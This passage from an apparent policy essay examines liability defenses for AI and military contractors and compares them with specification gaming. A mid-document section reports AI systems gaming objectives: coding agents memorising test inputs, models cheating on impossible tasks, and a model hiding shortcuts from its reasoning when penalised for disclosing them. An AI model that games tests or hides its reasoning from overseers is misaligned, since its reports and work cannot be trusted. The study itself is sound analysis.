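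The FTC took action against Evolv in November 2024, alleging that it had falsely advertised its scanners as able to detect all weapons, and more accurately than metal detectors. Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), prohibits claims about detection or testing that Evolv can't support with reliable evidence. It also let some schools cancel their contracts, but it gave nothing to injured students.

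A year earlier, Htoo had sued Evolv, its reseller, the school district and the city, according to Louisville Public Media's *N.Y. student sues company that makes JCPS’ new weapons detectors* (2023). His lawyers alleged that Evolv had paid for and edited a report that it presented as "fully independent". Evolv declined to comment on the suit. The district later sued Evolv, according to IPVM's *School Responds, Sues Evolv*.

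A second suit followed the death of Serenity Baker, 14, in March 2025 at a middle school in Killeen, Texas. Another student stabbed her with a 3.5-inch folding knife, according to KXXV's *Father of student stabbed, killed at school sues Killeen ISD, Evolv Technologies*. Her father alleges that the scanner wasn't working at the time. KXXV's *Wrongful death lawsuit dropped against Killeen ISD, continues against Evolv Technology* reports that he has dropped his claims against the school district but not those against Evolv, which include defective design and fraudulent misrepresentation.

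Evolv doesn't seem to have invoked the SAFETY Act in either case, and the secretary doesn't seem to have declared either stabbing an act of terrorism. *Boyle* wouldn't help the company, because its customers were school districts and no federal official chose the scanner for them. So Evolv faces these claims under ordinary state law. The cap would apply if the same scanner missed the same knife in an attack that the secretary declared an act of terrorism.

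The FTC order didn't end DHS's approvals. In June 2026, Evolv (2026) announced that DHS had also designated its AI bag scanner.

Omnilert's AI gun-detection cameras show more clearly how a condition of use can matter. In January 2025, they failed to detect a handgun before a student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. The school system's spokesman said the shooter "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read". An injured student sued Omnilert in May 2026, according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. Under *Boyle*, a court would ask whether officials had studied how the cameras detect guns. If DHS had certified such a system and the secretary had declared the shooting terrorism, it would probably not matter whether anyone had considered distance.

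### Immunity for published documentation

Senator Cynthia Lummis has proposed protecting AI developers that publish information about their models, without requiring government review. She introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, on June 12, 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025* lists no further progress, and the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

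The bill would make a developer immune from civil liability for a product's errors, but only when a "learned professional", such as a licensed doctor or engineer, uses the product to serve a client. Before release, the developer would have to publish a model card describing the training data, tests, intended uses and limitations. It would also have to publish a "model specification", meaning the instructions that shape the model's behavior, such as hidden prompts and the guidelines for people who rate its answers. The developer could black out trade secrets unrelated to safety if it justified each redaction in writing. Professionals would also have to receive clear documentation of known limitations and failure modes from the developer.

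The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new material failure mode. If it missed the deadline, it would lose the immunity only for later harm caused by the missing update. The bill wouldn't protect recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud.

Builders of military systems would gain little. An officer clearing a firing range has no client, so the surveyor in the Alaska example could still sue. But suppose a radiologist at a veterans' hospital uses an AI product that misses a patient's tumor because the image came from an unusual type of scanner. If the developer had never tested the product on that type, it would have no known limitation to disclose, and it would keep its immunity unless skipping the test was reckless. The patient could still bring a claim against the government, but would have to show the hospital's staff were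 careless.

### The European rule

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, whether or not they were careless. It expressly covers software and contains no exception for military products. As corrected in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product is meant to prevent harm, courts must consider any failure to prevent it, which would help a student if the Utica case arose in Europe. The manufacturer could not reduce what it owes by showing that the attacker or the school's staff also contributed to the injury.

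A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect "is due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". Suppose a law limits the strength of a scanner's magnetic field, and no scanner within the limit can detect a thin blade. The law caused the weakness, so the manufacturer probably has a defense. If the law requires only that scanners detect guns, the manufacturer is free to build one that also detects knives, so compliance didn't cause the failure to detect them. Justice Scalia's air conditioner example depends on the same distinction.

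A buyer's specification differs from a binding regulation because it binds the manufacturer only by contract. The directive doesn't explicitly exclude such specifications from the defense, but its other rules suggest that they fall outside it. A contract can't limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person, and a third party's mistake, such as a buyer's bad specification, doesn't reduce the amount. A separate defense for following instructions protects only component makers. The case would be harder if a defense ministry issued its specification as a binding regulation.

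A component maker isn't liable if the defect comes from the finished product's design or its manufacturer's instructions. If a drone company tells a software supplier to train a model without snow images, the supplier may escape liability. The drone company remains liable, so the injured person still has someone to sue, which is often not true when the defense in *Boyle* succeeds.

The directive may leave a gap when a ministry assembles the system itself. An organization that builds a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so the software supplier could blame the ministry's instructions. But a manufacturer that neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service isn't liable, and the directive defines both in terms of commercial activity. The ministry could argue that military use isn't commercial. If that argument succeeded, the victim would have to rely on national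 law about suing the state.

The directive also treats unknown dangers differently from *Boyle*. A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, not just that it was unaware of the defect itself. Member states may remove this defense for some products. The builder in the Alaska example, which never tested its model in snow, could not use this defense, because anyone could have found the weakness by giving the model pictures of people in snow.

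### A rule, a certificate and an order

A manufacturer that can't sell a safer product without breaking the law has a strong excuse, because public authorities made the choice and it binds competitors too. A builder following a customer's order may also be unable to change the design, but it accepted that limit when it signed the contract. It could usually have refused, though one maker of Agent Orange could not. The people who later get hurt had no part in the contract, so the excuse depends on whether an official really made the choice on the public's behalf.

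A certified seller is free to make its scanner safer, although DHS must approve any material change if the seller wants to keep its protection. That protection therefore has to be justified by the public being better off with an imperfect product than with none. This is hard to verify, because DHS has to judge what the seller would have done without protection. According to the FTC, school systems make up half of Evolv's business, and most violence in schools falls outside the Act, so protection can hardly be the company's only reason to sell.

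The differences matter most when the standard omits the condition that led to the harm.

| What the builder relies on | Who wrote the standard | Effect of an omitted condition | Who else may owe the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legal requirement (EU directive) | Lawmakers or regulators | No defense, unless obeying the rule caused the defect | Other companies liable for the same product |
| A federal customer's order (*Boyle*) | The buyer, or the builder with the buyer's approval | The defense can succeed if officials evaluated the dangerous feature | Sometimes the government |
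| A DHS certificate, after an act of terrorism | The seller | The defense succeeds unless the seller deceived DHS or changed the product without approval | The attacker |
| Published documentation (RISE Act, not law) | The developer | Immunity applies unless the developer knew of the problem or was reckless | The professional or their employer |

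## Does the defense reward meeting the text and missing the purpose?

If meeting the specification is enough to avoid liability, a company has less reason to spend money preparing for conditions the specification leaves out. AI researchers study a similar problem in systems that learn to score well on a stated objective without achieving its purpose.

### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects about 60 cases in which an AI system satisfied the wording of an objective but missed its purpose. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and was easier than stacking.

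Krakovna and colleagues attribute the failure to the reward, not the learning algorithm, which worked as intended. A fuller reward would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Designers easily miss such requirements, and many of their false assumptions concern details that "simply never occurred" to them. A better algorithm may also find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so specifying the objective correctly matters more as algorithms improve.

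*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that write software on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. For each task, the agent received a written specification and tests that it could run while it worked, each checking one feature at a time. A second set of tests, which the agents never saw, combined the features as real users would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test required both in one query.

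Every model scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but many scored far lower on the hidden ones. On tasks with a reference solution of under 10,000 lines of code, the largest gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points. On tasks with more than 25,000 lines, it was 100 points, because an agent passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. One agent was supposed to write a compiler but delivered a 2,900-line program that had only memorized the test inputs.

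Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as gaming, but some of it may be lack of skill. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if they tried to combine the features and couldn't. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by using coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, so every pass involves cheating. Leading models often cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more.

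### The builder as optimizer

In the proposed analogy, the contract is the objective, the acceptance test is the score, and the builder is the optimizer. The omitted condition is the gap between what the buyer wrote and what the buyer wanted. In the Alaska example, the Army got a model that passed its test but missed most people in snow.

The Lego arm resembles the builder in the Alaska example more closely than the coding agents do. The builder kept its contract, and the arm did exactly what earned the reward. The hidden tests in *SpecBench* require nothing beyond the written specification, so a coding agent that fails them has in effect broken its contract.

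But the builder may not have gamed anything, because it may never have thought about snow. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) cites a well-known list of the ways AI systems cause accidents, which separates reward hacking (another name for gaming) from harmful side effects and from differences between the conditions of training and of use. A model that fails in snow because its training data contained none is an example of the last. The analogy fits better if the builder suspected the weakness and didn't fix it, or deliberately avoided finding out. Whether the contractor defense encourages this depends on the incentives it gives builders.

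### Work that nobody measures

Writers on management and economics described the human version of this problem long before AI researchers did. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) updates a 1975 article about organizations that reward one kind of behavior and hope for another. One insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and it measured accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Customers complained about underpayment but rarely about overpayment, so new employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr also lists companies that hope for quality but reward "shipping on schedule, even with defects". The causes include a fascination with objective measures and too much attention to the parts of a job that are easy to see, both of which an acceptance test can encourage.

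Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model the idea mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, an agent divides its effort among several tasks. The employer can observe only noisy measures of that effort and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus that rises with those measures.

A simple version has two tasks. Let t₁ be a builder's effort on the conditions in the acceptance test, and t₂ its effort on all other conditions. The buyer measures only the first, so the builder's pay is β + α(t₁ + noise), where β is the fixed sum and α is the strength of the bonus. If the cost of effort depends only on the total, the builder chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximize

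αt₁ − C(t₁ + t₂).

An hour of work takes the same effort on either task, but only the first task brings in money, so the builder puts no work into the second (t₂ = 0). A larger bonus raises t₁ but leaves t₂ at zero. With no bonus, the builder gains nothing by favoring either task.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can work better than a bonus even when the employer has a good measure of one task. In general, the harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the case for rewarding the one that is easy to measure. They mention the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. But fixed pay relies on people doing a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

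In this model, liability for injuries acts as a negative payment tied to t₂. An accident is a late and crude measure of how well the builder handled untested conditions. When the contractor defense applies, it removes the negative payment but leaves the reward for passing the test.

The form of the contract matters too. Kerr treats the cost-plus contract, which repays a builder's costs and adds a fee, as a clear case of rewarding spending while hoping for economy. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite work by the economists Laffont and Tirole that explains such contracts partly by a concern for quality. Both views can be right, because a builder that recovers its costs has less reason to skimp on work for untested conditions but also less reason to save money elsewhere.

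Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield connect this economics to AI. They argue that contracts and reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons: people can't foresee every circumstance, writing more terms takes time and money, and some goals are too hard to state or check. Their main example is a robot that earns rewards for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward function doesn't cover vases.

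A human mover whose contract also didn't mention the vase would still walk around it, because she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Law and custom supply the term her contract lacks. Injury law does the same for people outside a contract, since it can make a builder liable for harming them. *Boyle* removes that liability if officials approved the dangerous feature and the other conditions hold. The builder's remaining reasons for care are then its other obligations, its reputation and its conscience.

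A contract may be incomplete because a party that knows about a missing circumstance avoids mentioning it, since raising it would reveal something that makes the contract less valuable. This cause has no obvious counterpart in an ordinary AI system.

### A $2 million fix

A hypothetical company is building self-driving supply trucks for the Army at a fixed price. It knows that the brakes sometimes respond late on wet gravel, which the specification doesn't mention. The delay has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident with $50 million of injuries. A $2 million fix would reduce the chance to 1 percent.

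The fix costs $2 million and cuts the expected loss by $4.5 million, from $5 million (10 percent of $50 million) to $500,000, so it is worth making. To see whether the builder makes it, assume that the builder cares only about its own money, that a liable builder pays for the whole loss, and that Army engineers have studied and approved the braking system. The table shows the builder's expected cost under three rules, in millions of dollars.

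| Rule | Say nothing, change nothing | Tell the Army, change nothing | Make the fix | Builder's cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | Make the fix |
| Full protection | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | Change nothing |
| Protection only if the builder discloses known dangers | 5.0 | 0 | 2.0 | Tell the Army |

(The $2 million for making the fix in the last row assumes that the builder also tells the Army about the remaining 1 percent risk.)

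Under full liability, the builder makes the fix and would try to add its $2.5 million of expected costs to the price. Justice Scalia worried about this kind of increase. Justice Brennan's answer in *Boyle* also holds here, because the higher price pays for a fix that reduces expected injuries by $4.5 million. Under full protection, the truck is cheaper, but the people it might hit bear an expected loss of $5 million.

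Under a rule that depends on disclosure, like the one in *Boyle*, the Army learns of the danger and must decide whether to spend $2 million to fix it. If it does, the truck becomes as safe as it would be under full liability. It may not, because injured soldiers can't sue the Army and so most of the savings wouldn't appear in its budget. The result depends on how much officials care about the people who might get hurt.

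Still, there is a good reason to leave the decision to the Army. Suppose the fix also slows the truck, reducing its military value to the Army by $4 million. The fix now costs $6 million in total, more than the $4.5 million it saves. A builder facing full liability would still want to make the fix, because it loses nothing from the lower speed unless the Army objects or pays less. The Army can weigh speed against safety, but only if it knows about the danger.

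The table also assumes that a court would always discover what the builder knew. If the chance were only 20 percent, keeping quiet would cost the builder an expected $1 million instead of $5 million. The builder would then tell the Army only if it expected the news to cost less than $1 million in lost or delayed business.

### When the builder prefers not to look

Now suppose the builder thinks there is a 25 percent chance that its brakes have this problem. A $200,000 study would settle whether they do.

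Under full liability, the builder commissions the study. If it does nothing, its expected cost is $1.25 million (25 percent of $5 million). If it studies the brakes and fixes any problem, its expected cost is $825,000 ($200,000 for the study plus 25 percent of $2.5 million). Making the fix without the study would cost more than $2 million. With these figures, the study is worth paying for when the chance of a problem is between 8 and 90 percent. Above 90 percent, the builder would do better to make the fix without it.

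The builder skips the $200,000 study under both full protection and the disclosure rule. The disclosure rule requires it to warn only of dangers it actually knows about, so without the study it has nothing to disclose and keeps its protection. Paying for the study might reveal a danger it would then have to disclose. The size of the risk doesn't change this calculation, at least until the builder's suspicion is so strong that a court would call it knowledge. Skipping the study saves the builder $200,000 but leaves everyone together $425,000 worse off than under full liability.

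The disclosure rule therefore works fairly well for dangers the builder has already found, but it discourages the builder from looking for others. This matters more for a learned model than for brakes, because engineers can often find a model's weaknesses only by testing it in new conditions.

Insurance would not necessarily correct this. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurers can make AI companies more careful by basing premiums on risk. They point to owners of commercial buildings who installed new roofs to get better rates. But an AI builder that expects the defense to protect it has little liability to insure, so a study that made its product safer would do little to lower its premium.

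### Paid changes and future contracts

The builder in the example has no reason to look for problems because it earns nothing from finding them. In practice, a builder might be paid to fix a problem it finds, because the government normally has to adjust the price when it changes the specification of a fixed-price contract. Suppose the Army would pay $2.3 million for the brake fix, leaving the builder a profit of $300,000. The $200,000 study would then be worth buying only if the chance of a problem were above two in three. If the chance were 25 percent, the profit would have to exceed $800,000.

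Crootof argues that military contractors make dependable products because they want to win more business, even though she thinks product liability doesn't reach them. If she is right about their motive, the defense may do less damage than the table suggests. The fix lowers the chance of an accident by nine percentage points, so it pays for itself if an accident would cost the builder more than about $22 million in future profits. With a 25 percent chance of a problem, the loss would have to be about $31 million to justify the study as well. A large contractor could easily lose that much on one canceled program, but a small software supplier might not have that much future business.

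Reputation also protects people only if the buyer learns that the builder's work was at fault. After an accident, the Army might blame the driver or its own choice of design, or it might keep the cause secret. A company can also lose business by being candid before a sale. Crootof notes that contractors' incentives discourage them from playing down what their technology can do, which is why Anthropic's public warning about its own models was so unusual. The hope of winning future contracts can therefore encourage both careful engineering and overconfident sales claims.

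### Who writes the objective, and who wants it silent

The Lego arm did not help design its reward, but military builders often help write their own specifications. The closest parallel in AI is what Krakovna and colleagues call reward tampering, in which a system changes the objective itself. They imagine a traffic system that makes drivers easier to satisfy by nudging them toward destinations that are easier to reach. A builder could likewise propose test images that its model already handles well, which would be more effective than exploiting a gap the Army left by accident.

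But the builder may be the only party that knows enough to make the specification's text match its purpose. An engineer who has watched earlier trucks slide on gravel can suggest a gravel test that no Army official would have thought of. A builder's involvement can therefore make a specification better or worse, and the contractor defense can apply either way.

The analogy also assumes that the buyer wanted more than it wrote down. Kerr gives hypocrisy as one cause of bad reward systems, meaning that the people in charge are sometimes getting what they want, whatever they say. Boettger and Greer (1994) argue more charitably, in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, that organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals and can have sound reasons to reward one and only hope for the other.

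An Army office that needs trucks by spring may find it easier if nobody brings up wet gravel. If the specification mentions it, the office has to pay for gravel tests and wait for the results. If the builder sends a written warning about it, an official has to accept the risk on the record or delay the program. But some silence is reasonable, because parties may plan to settle a point later, when they know more, or to let a court fill the gap, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain.

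If the buyer prefers that the specification not mention gravel, a builder that ignores gravel has not cheated the buyer. In specification gaming, by contrast, the people who wrote the objective are usually the ones disappointed, as when the designers of the Lego task didn't get their stack of blocks. In the truck example, the Army may get much of what it wanted, on time and at a good price, while the loss falls on a pedestrian who had no say in the specification.

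### Intent and selection

A company can exploit a gap on purpose, as when its engineers notice that the specification omits gravel, work out that a fix would cost $2 million, and agree not to mention it. The Lego arm had no such plan, because its training reinforced the movements that raised its score. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard this as a seemingly critical difference. People come to a contract with their own goals and need a reason to serve someone else's, whereas the designer sets the AI system's goal. They add that a conflict still arises whenever the stated reward differs from what people want, even if the system is not advanced enough to resist correction.

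The difference matters in law because a builder can lose its protection because of what it knew or because it committed fraud. A court can read a company's emails and question its engineers under oath, but it has no comparable way to establish what a trained model intended, or whether the model intended anything.

Builders can also end up building to the text of a specification without anyone intending it. Suppose the Army always chooses the cheapest truck that passes its test. Companies that spend money preparing their trucks for gravel will lose to companies that don't, and the winners may never have thought about gravel at all. Zhao and colleagues found a possible counterpart in software. One of their search methods always kept the version of a program with the best visible score so far. With OpenAI's coding agent Codex, this method produced a larger gap between visible and hidden scores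 than the other methods did, but with another agent, OpenCode, it did better than a branching search.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty discouraged a model from disclosing shortcuts in its written reasoning. The share of shortcuts it took without disclosing them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A builder that expects to lose a contract for admitting a danger has a similar reason to keep quiet. The comparison with the warning condition goes no further, because the condition penalizes silence instead of disclosure and applies to companies that can deliberately choose what to reveal.

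## What evidence is there that suppliers or buyers do this?

The truck example shows what a company would do if it cared only about money, but not how often real companies behave that way. When a product passes its test and then fails in use, the builder may have known about the problem and kept quiet, the buyer may have asked for the wrong thing, or neither side may have thought of the problem. The failure alone rarely shows which of these happened, so one also needs evidence of what each side knew and when.

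### Vests that passed when new

The strongest evidence of a supplier exploiting a gap in a specification comes from bulletproof vests. The National Institute of Justice, part of the U.S. Justice Department, sets a standard for police body armor. Until 2005, a model complied if new vests stopped the specified bullets. The tests did not cover vests that officers had worn through months of heat, humidity and light.

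Many vests contained Zylon, a strong synthetic fiber that only the Japanese company Toyobo made. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Third Status Report to the Attorney General on Body Armor Safety Initiative* (2005), more than 260 models of Zylon vest from 16 manufacturers complied with the standard, and police may have had over 240,000 such vests in 2003. That summer, a bullet went through the front of a fairly new Zylon vest and seriously injured a police officer in Forest Hills, Pennsylvania. The vest was supposed to stop that kind of bullet. This was the first such failure of a compliant vest reported to the institute.

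The institute then tested 103 used Zylon vests from police departments around the country, firing six shots at each. At least one bullet went through 60 vests (58 percent). The other 43 stopped every bullet, but most bent inward further than the standard allows. Only four vests met every requirement for new armor, and officers could not tell a good vest from a bad one by looking at it.

Preliminary research linked the weakness to a ring of atoms in the Zylon molecule that broke after exposure to moisture and light. The institute did not prove that this caused the injury in Forest Hills. When it artificially aged vests of the same model and shot at them, no bullet went through.

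Toyobo disclosed in a technical bulletin, revised in 2001, that Zylon lost strength in high heat, high humidity and light. The government's complaint was about how quickly the fiber weakened in ordinary conditions. According to the Justice Department's *Japanese Fiber Manufacturer to Pay $66 Million for Alleged False Claims*, Toyobo knew from at least 2001 that normal heat and humidity made the vests unfit for use. The department alleged that the company published misleading data that understated the problem. When Second Chance, the maker of the Forest Hills vest, recalled some of its Zylon vests in late 2003, Toyobo allegedly ran a public relations campaign to keep other vest makers buying the fiber. The government said the campaign delayed its investigation by several years.

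Toyobo agreed in 2018 to pay $66 million under the False Claims Act. Aaron Westrick, a former Second Chance employee who brought one of the two lawsuits, received $5.8 million. The Justice Department had already recovered more than $66 million from individuals and 16 other entities, including vest makers, weavers and trading companies. One was the importer Itochu, which paid $6.75 million over allegations that it too had known of the problem, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Maker of Defective Bulletproof Vests Repays $6.75 Million for False Claims*. The Toyobo settlement included no finding of liability, and suits against Honeywell and the former head of Second Chance were still pending at the time.

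If the allegations are true, Toyobo knowingly exploited a gap in the standard. Passing the test did not protect it from a fraud claim. The evidence about the vest makers is more mixed, since the settlements covered companies at several points in the supply chain that may have known different things. The institute's omission looks like an honest oversight, because it had no report of a compliant vest failing until 2003. Still, officers wear vests for years, so someone writing a standard for vests could have thought of aging without knowing any chemistry.

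In August 2005, the institute announced interim requirements under which a vest containing the chemical in Zylon would no longer comply unless its maker provided satisfactory evidence that the vest would keep stopping bullets throughout its declared warranty period. Makers of all vests also had to disclose the materials they used. This made the maker responsible for showing how a Zylon vest performed in the omitted condition. A maker could meet the requirement more easily by declaring a shorter warranty, but a police department would at least see that warranty before buying.

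Other suspected cases have the same problem of proof. Aearo's staff knew what their earplug tests had shown, but no court decided whether the company hid a danger from the Army. The closest parallel in AI is the Federal Trade Commission's case against Evolv, but it concerned alleged false advertising, not a gap in a buyer's specification, and the settlement did not establish what the company knew.

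### Requirements that left out the mission

The problem with the P-8A Poseidon, a Navy patrol aircraft whose primary mission is to find and sink submarines, lay in the buyer's requirements. J. Michael Gilmore, who ran the Pentagon's office of operational test and evaluation (DOT&E), wrote in its *FY 2013 Annual Report* (2014) that a P-8A could meet all its key requirements and still have serious shortfalls in its mission. In an extreme case, the contractor could comply by delivering a reliable aircraft that had radios and self-protection equipment and could carry weapons and sonobuoys (floating listening devices) the required distance, even if it had "no mission capability whatsoever".

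Gilmore was describing what the requirements permitted, not the aircraft the Navy received. His office, DOT&E, found that the P-8A's flight performance met or exceeded requirements (*P-8A Poseidon Multi-Mission Maritime Aircraft (MMA)*). But Representative Jackie Speier quoted his office as finding the plane ineffective at hunting submarines and at reconnaissance over large areas, and asked why the Pentagon had still authorized full-rate production on January 3, 2014. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, replied that the Navy was introducing the aircraft in phases and that the missing capabilities were "coming", according to *Top Weapons Buyer Disputes P-8 Testing Woes* (2014).

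By 2015, a new sensor system let the P-8A search wide areas for submarines effectively in some test conditions, although DOT&E found that it still did not deliver everything the Navy required.

Kendall's answer suggests that the Pentagon knew about the shortfall and chose to field an incomplete aircraft. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the builder, Boeing, exploited the weak requirements. The key requirements are only a short list of priorities, and the full contract may have been more demanding. But the key requirements matter because, as Gilmore noted, program reviews during development typically measure progress against them. A program can therefore appear to be on track for years without anyone checking whether the aircraft can do its main job.

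Gilmore also criticized requirements that name only a few conditions of use when the armed forces "will certainly employ the system in other conditions". He attributed this practice to a common worry among buyers that testing will become unwieldy or excessive without a limited list of conditions. Buyers can therefore omit a condition deliberately to save time and money, even if nobody decided that it was unimportant.

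He responded by testing outside the written requirements. The Navy has a remotely controlled ship that carries the same radars and weapons as some of its warships. Because it has no crew on board, testers can fire missiles at it from distances that would be too dangerous for a crewed ship. According to DOT&E, these tests exposed critical problems in the defenses of aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and the Navy corrected many of them. A buyer that pays for such tests doesn't have to rely on the builder to reveal the weaknesses.

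Buyers also write rewards that fail to serve their purpose. In recent years the Pentagon paid F-35 contractors hundreds of millions of dollars in fees meant to encourage on-time delivery. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) found that the contractor could deliver an aircraft up to 60 days late and still earn part of the fee. The Pentagon had agreed to these terms, so the contractor did not need to hide the delay to be paid.

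### A headset with no passing grade

The Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) is a pair of goggles that displays digital information in a soldier's line of sight. Microsoft won the contract in 2018. The Army made soldiers' opinions central to the design and held repeated trials, surveying the soldiers afterward. It wanted to tie the program's success directly to whether soldiers accepted the goggles.

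The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) found in *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) that program officials asked dozens of survey questions about user acceptance of the goggles but set no minimum result, because Army policy did not require one. The auditors warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on goggles that soldiers might not want to use. They recommended that the Army set a measurable threshold before the next trial and check that the goggles met it before starting production.

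The Army objected that $21.88 billion was a ten-year ceiling that included possible sales to other services and foreign governments. It also argued that soldiers' opinions are hard to measure objectively, since fatigue, weather and familiarity with old equipment affect them. Soldiers had at first disliked night-vision goggles, machine guns and the vehicles that replaced horses. The auditors replied that each program could choose its own threshold.

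A threshold set in advance makes it harder for officials to explain away a bad result, but it also gives the builder a new score to aim for. If 70 percent of soldiers had to recommend the goggles, for example, the builder would have an incentive to push for short trials in mild weather.

Other measures had already shown problems. Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them* reports that in 2022, soldiers wearing the first version hit fewer targets and engaged them more slowly than with their existing equipment. They also reported headaches, motion sickness, and eye and neck strain. In June 2026, GAO reported that nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions would go into storage, though some might be used for testing. It put the program's cost at about $1.8 billion, far below the ceiling. The Army told Task & Purpose that the reliability of these units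 was "not acceptable", and that it had finished buying them before it decided not to issue them.

Malone (2026), an assistant inspector general, gave Congress a different explanation in *Statement of Ms. Carmen Malone*. She blamed rapidly changing requirements that pushed the program toward immature technology. If she is right, requiring a minimum level of user acceptance might have stopped the purchase sooner, but it would not have produced a good headset.

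The Army may have first omitted the threshold by oversight, but after the April 2022 audit the omission was a choice, because the Army had been warned and disputed the recommendation. The public findings don't show that Microsoft exploited the omission, though the auditors examined the Army's management and not the company's conduct. Malone described a similar choice by the Navy, which declared its Triton drone ready for initial use despite unresolved problems in testing, then spent $83.1 million retrofitting two of the drones.

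In *Has the law of products liability kept up with current military contractor practice*, Skubisz-Gonzalez asks whether the Army could ever have given Microsoft, or Anduril after it took over the contract in 2025, specifications precise enough for the *Boyle* defense. A user acceptance threshold would not have helped either company much, because it leaves the design to the builder, as does the cooling capacity requirement in Justice Scalia's air conditioner example.

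### Job training and the calendar

Famous failures can't show how common gaming is, because few people write reports about contracts that worked. Some of the best statistical evidence on it comes from a federal program that trained disadvantaged people for jobs. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe how more than 620 training centers responded when the Labor Department began rewarding them for results in the 1980s. The centers were local agencies, not private contractors, and the rewards were modest additions to their budgets.

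The department wanted training to raise trainees' long-term earnings. Measuring that properly is slow and expensive. An experimental evaluation of only 16 centers took seven years and cost over $21 million by one estimate. The department therefore used a quick substitute, the share of trainees who had a job on the day the center officially closed their case.

The centers had some control over that day. Under an earlier program, some had kept people on their books for two or three years after last seeing them, apparently to avoid recording them as failures. The department then required centers to close a case once 90 days had passed without any training, but they could still choose when to close it within that period. On average, centers closed cases immediately if trainees had jobs when their training ended. Otherwise they waited, closing the case as soon as the person found work and recording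 a failure only when the 90 days ran out. If the centers had closed every case on the last day of training, their employment rates would have been about 20 percent lower.

Waiting might have been good for trainees, if the centers were using the time to help them find work. The centers' behavior at the end of the financial year suggests otherwise. Suppose a center needs a 64 percent employment rate to earn its award. It has closed 200 cases this year, and has 10 more unemployed trainees whose cases it can close now or carry into next year. (The figures are invented.)

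| Trainees with jobs, out of 200 | Rate if the center waits | Rate if it closes the 10 cases now | Best choice for the center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 75.0% | 71.4% | Close them, since it still earns the award |
| 130 | 65.0% | 61.9% | Wait, since closing them would lose the award |
| 100 | 50.0% | 47.6% | Close them, since the award is already lost |

The real centers followed this pattern, closing the cases of unemployed trainees sooner when they were doing very well or very badly against their target. The trainees' needs can't easily explain this timing, so it is good evidence that managers understood the gap and used it.

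The gaming also seems to have done harm. The centers that gamed the dates most had the smallest gains in trainees' earnings. Courty and Marschke think that keeping track of dates took staff time away from training. But badly run centers may have both trained people poorly and gamed the dates more, in which case the gaming would be partly a symptom of bad management.

In 1990 the department switched to measuring employment and earnings over the three months after a case closed. Courty and Marschke surveyed staff at 13 centers about the change. Nine of the 11 administrators who answered the relevant questions said case managers had begun to monitor trainees until the three months were up. Some centers paid for childcare, transport or clothing during that time, and case managers pressed employers to keep trainees on until the third month. All the administrators said contact stopped after the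 third month. Some of this help may have led to lasting jobs, but the centers had also shifted their attention to the new measurement date.

The department kept revising its measures as it learned how the centers responded. Courty and Marschke argue that this is hard to avoid, because the people who design a measure know less about daily operations than the people it applies to. An Army office that writes an acceptance test for a company's model has the same disadvantage.

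*A General Test of Gaming*, a later paper by Courty and Marschke, proposes a way to detect gaming without observing it directly. If people game a measure, it should track the organization's true goal less closely once rewards depend on it. Data from a public organization fit that prediction. In *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, Barnow and Smith (2004) reviewed the wider research and found that performance management systems mostly failed to encourage more effective training but did encourage strategic behavior and "cream skimming", choosing applicants who are likely to succeed anyway.

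These studies show that people with an ordinary stake in a score will exploit its gaps even for a small reward, but they don't show what companies do when the gap concerns physical safety, where a failure can kill someone and ruin a reputation.

### Small aircraft after 1994

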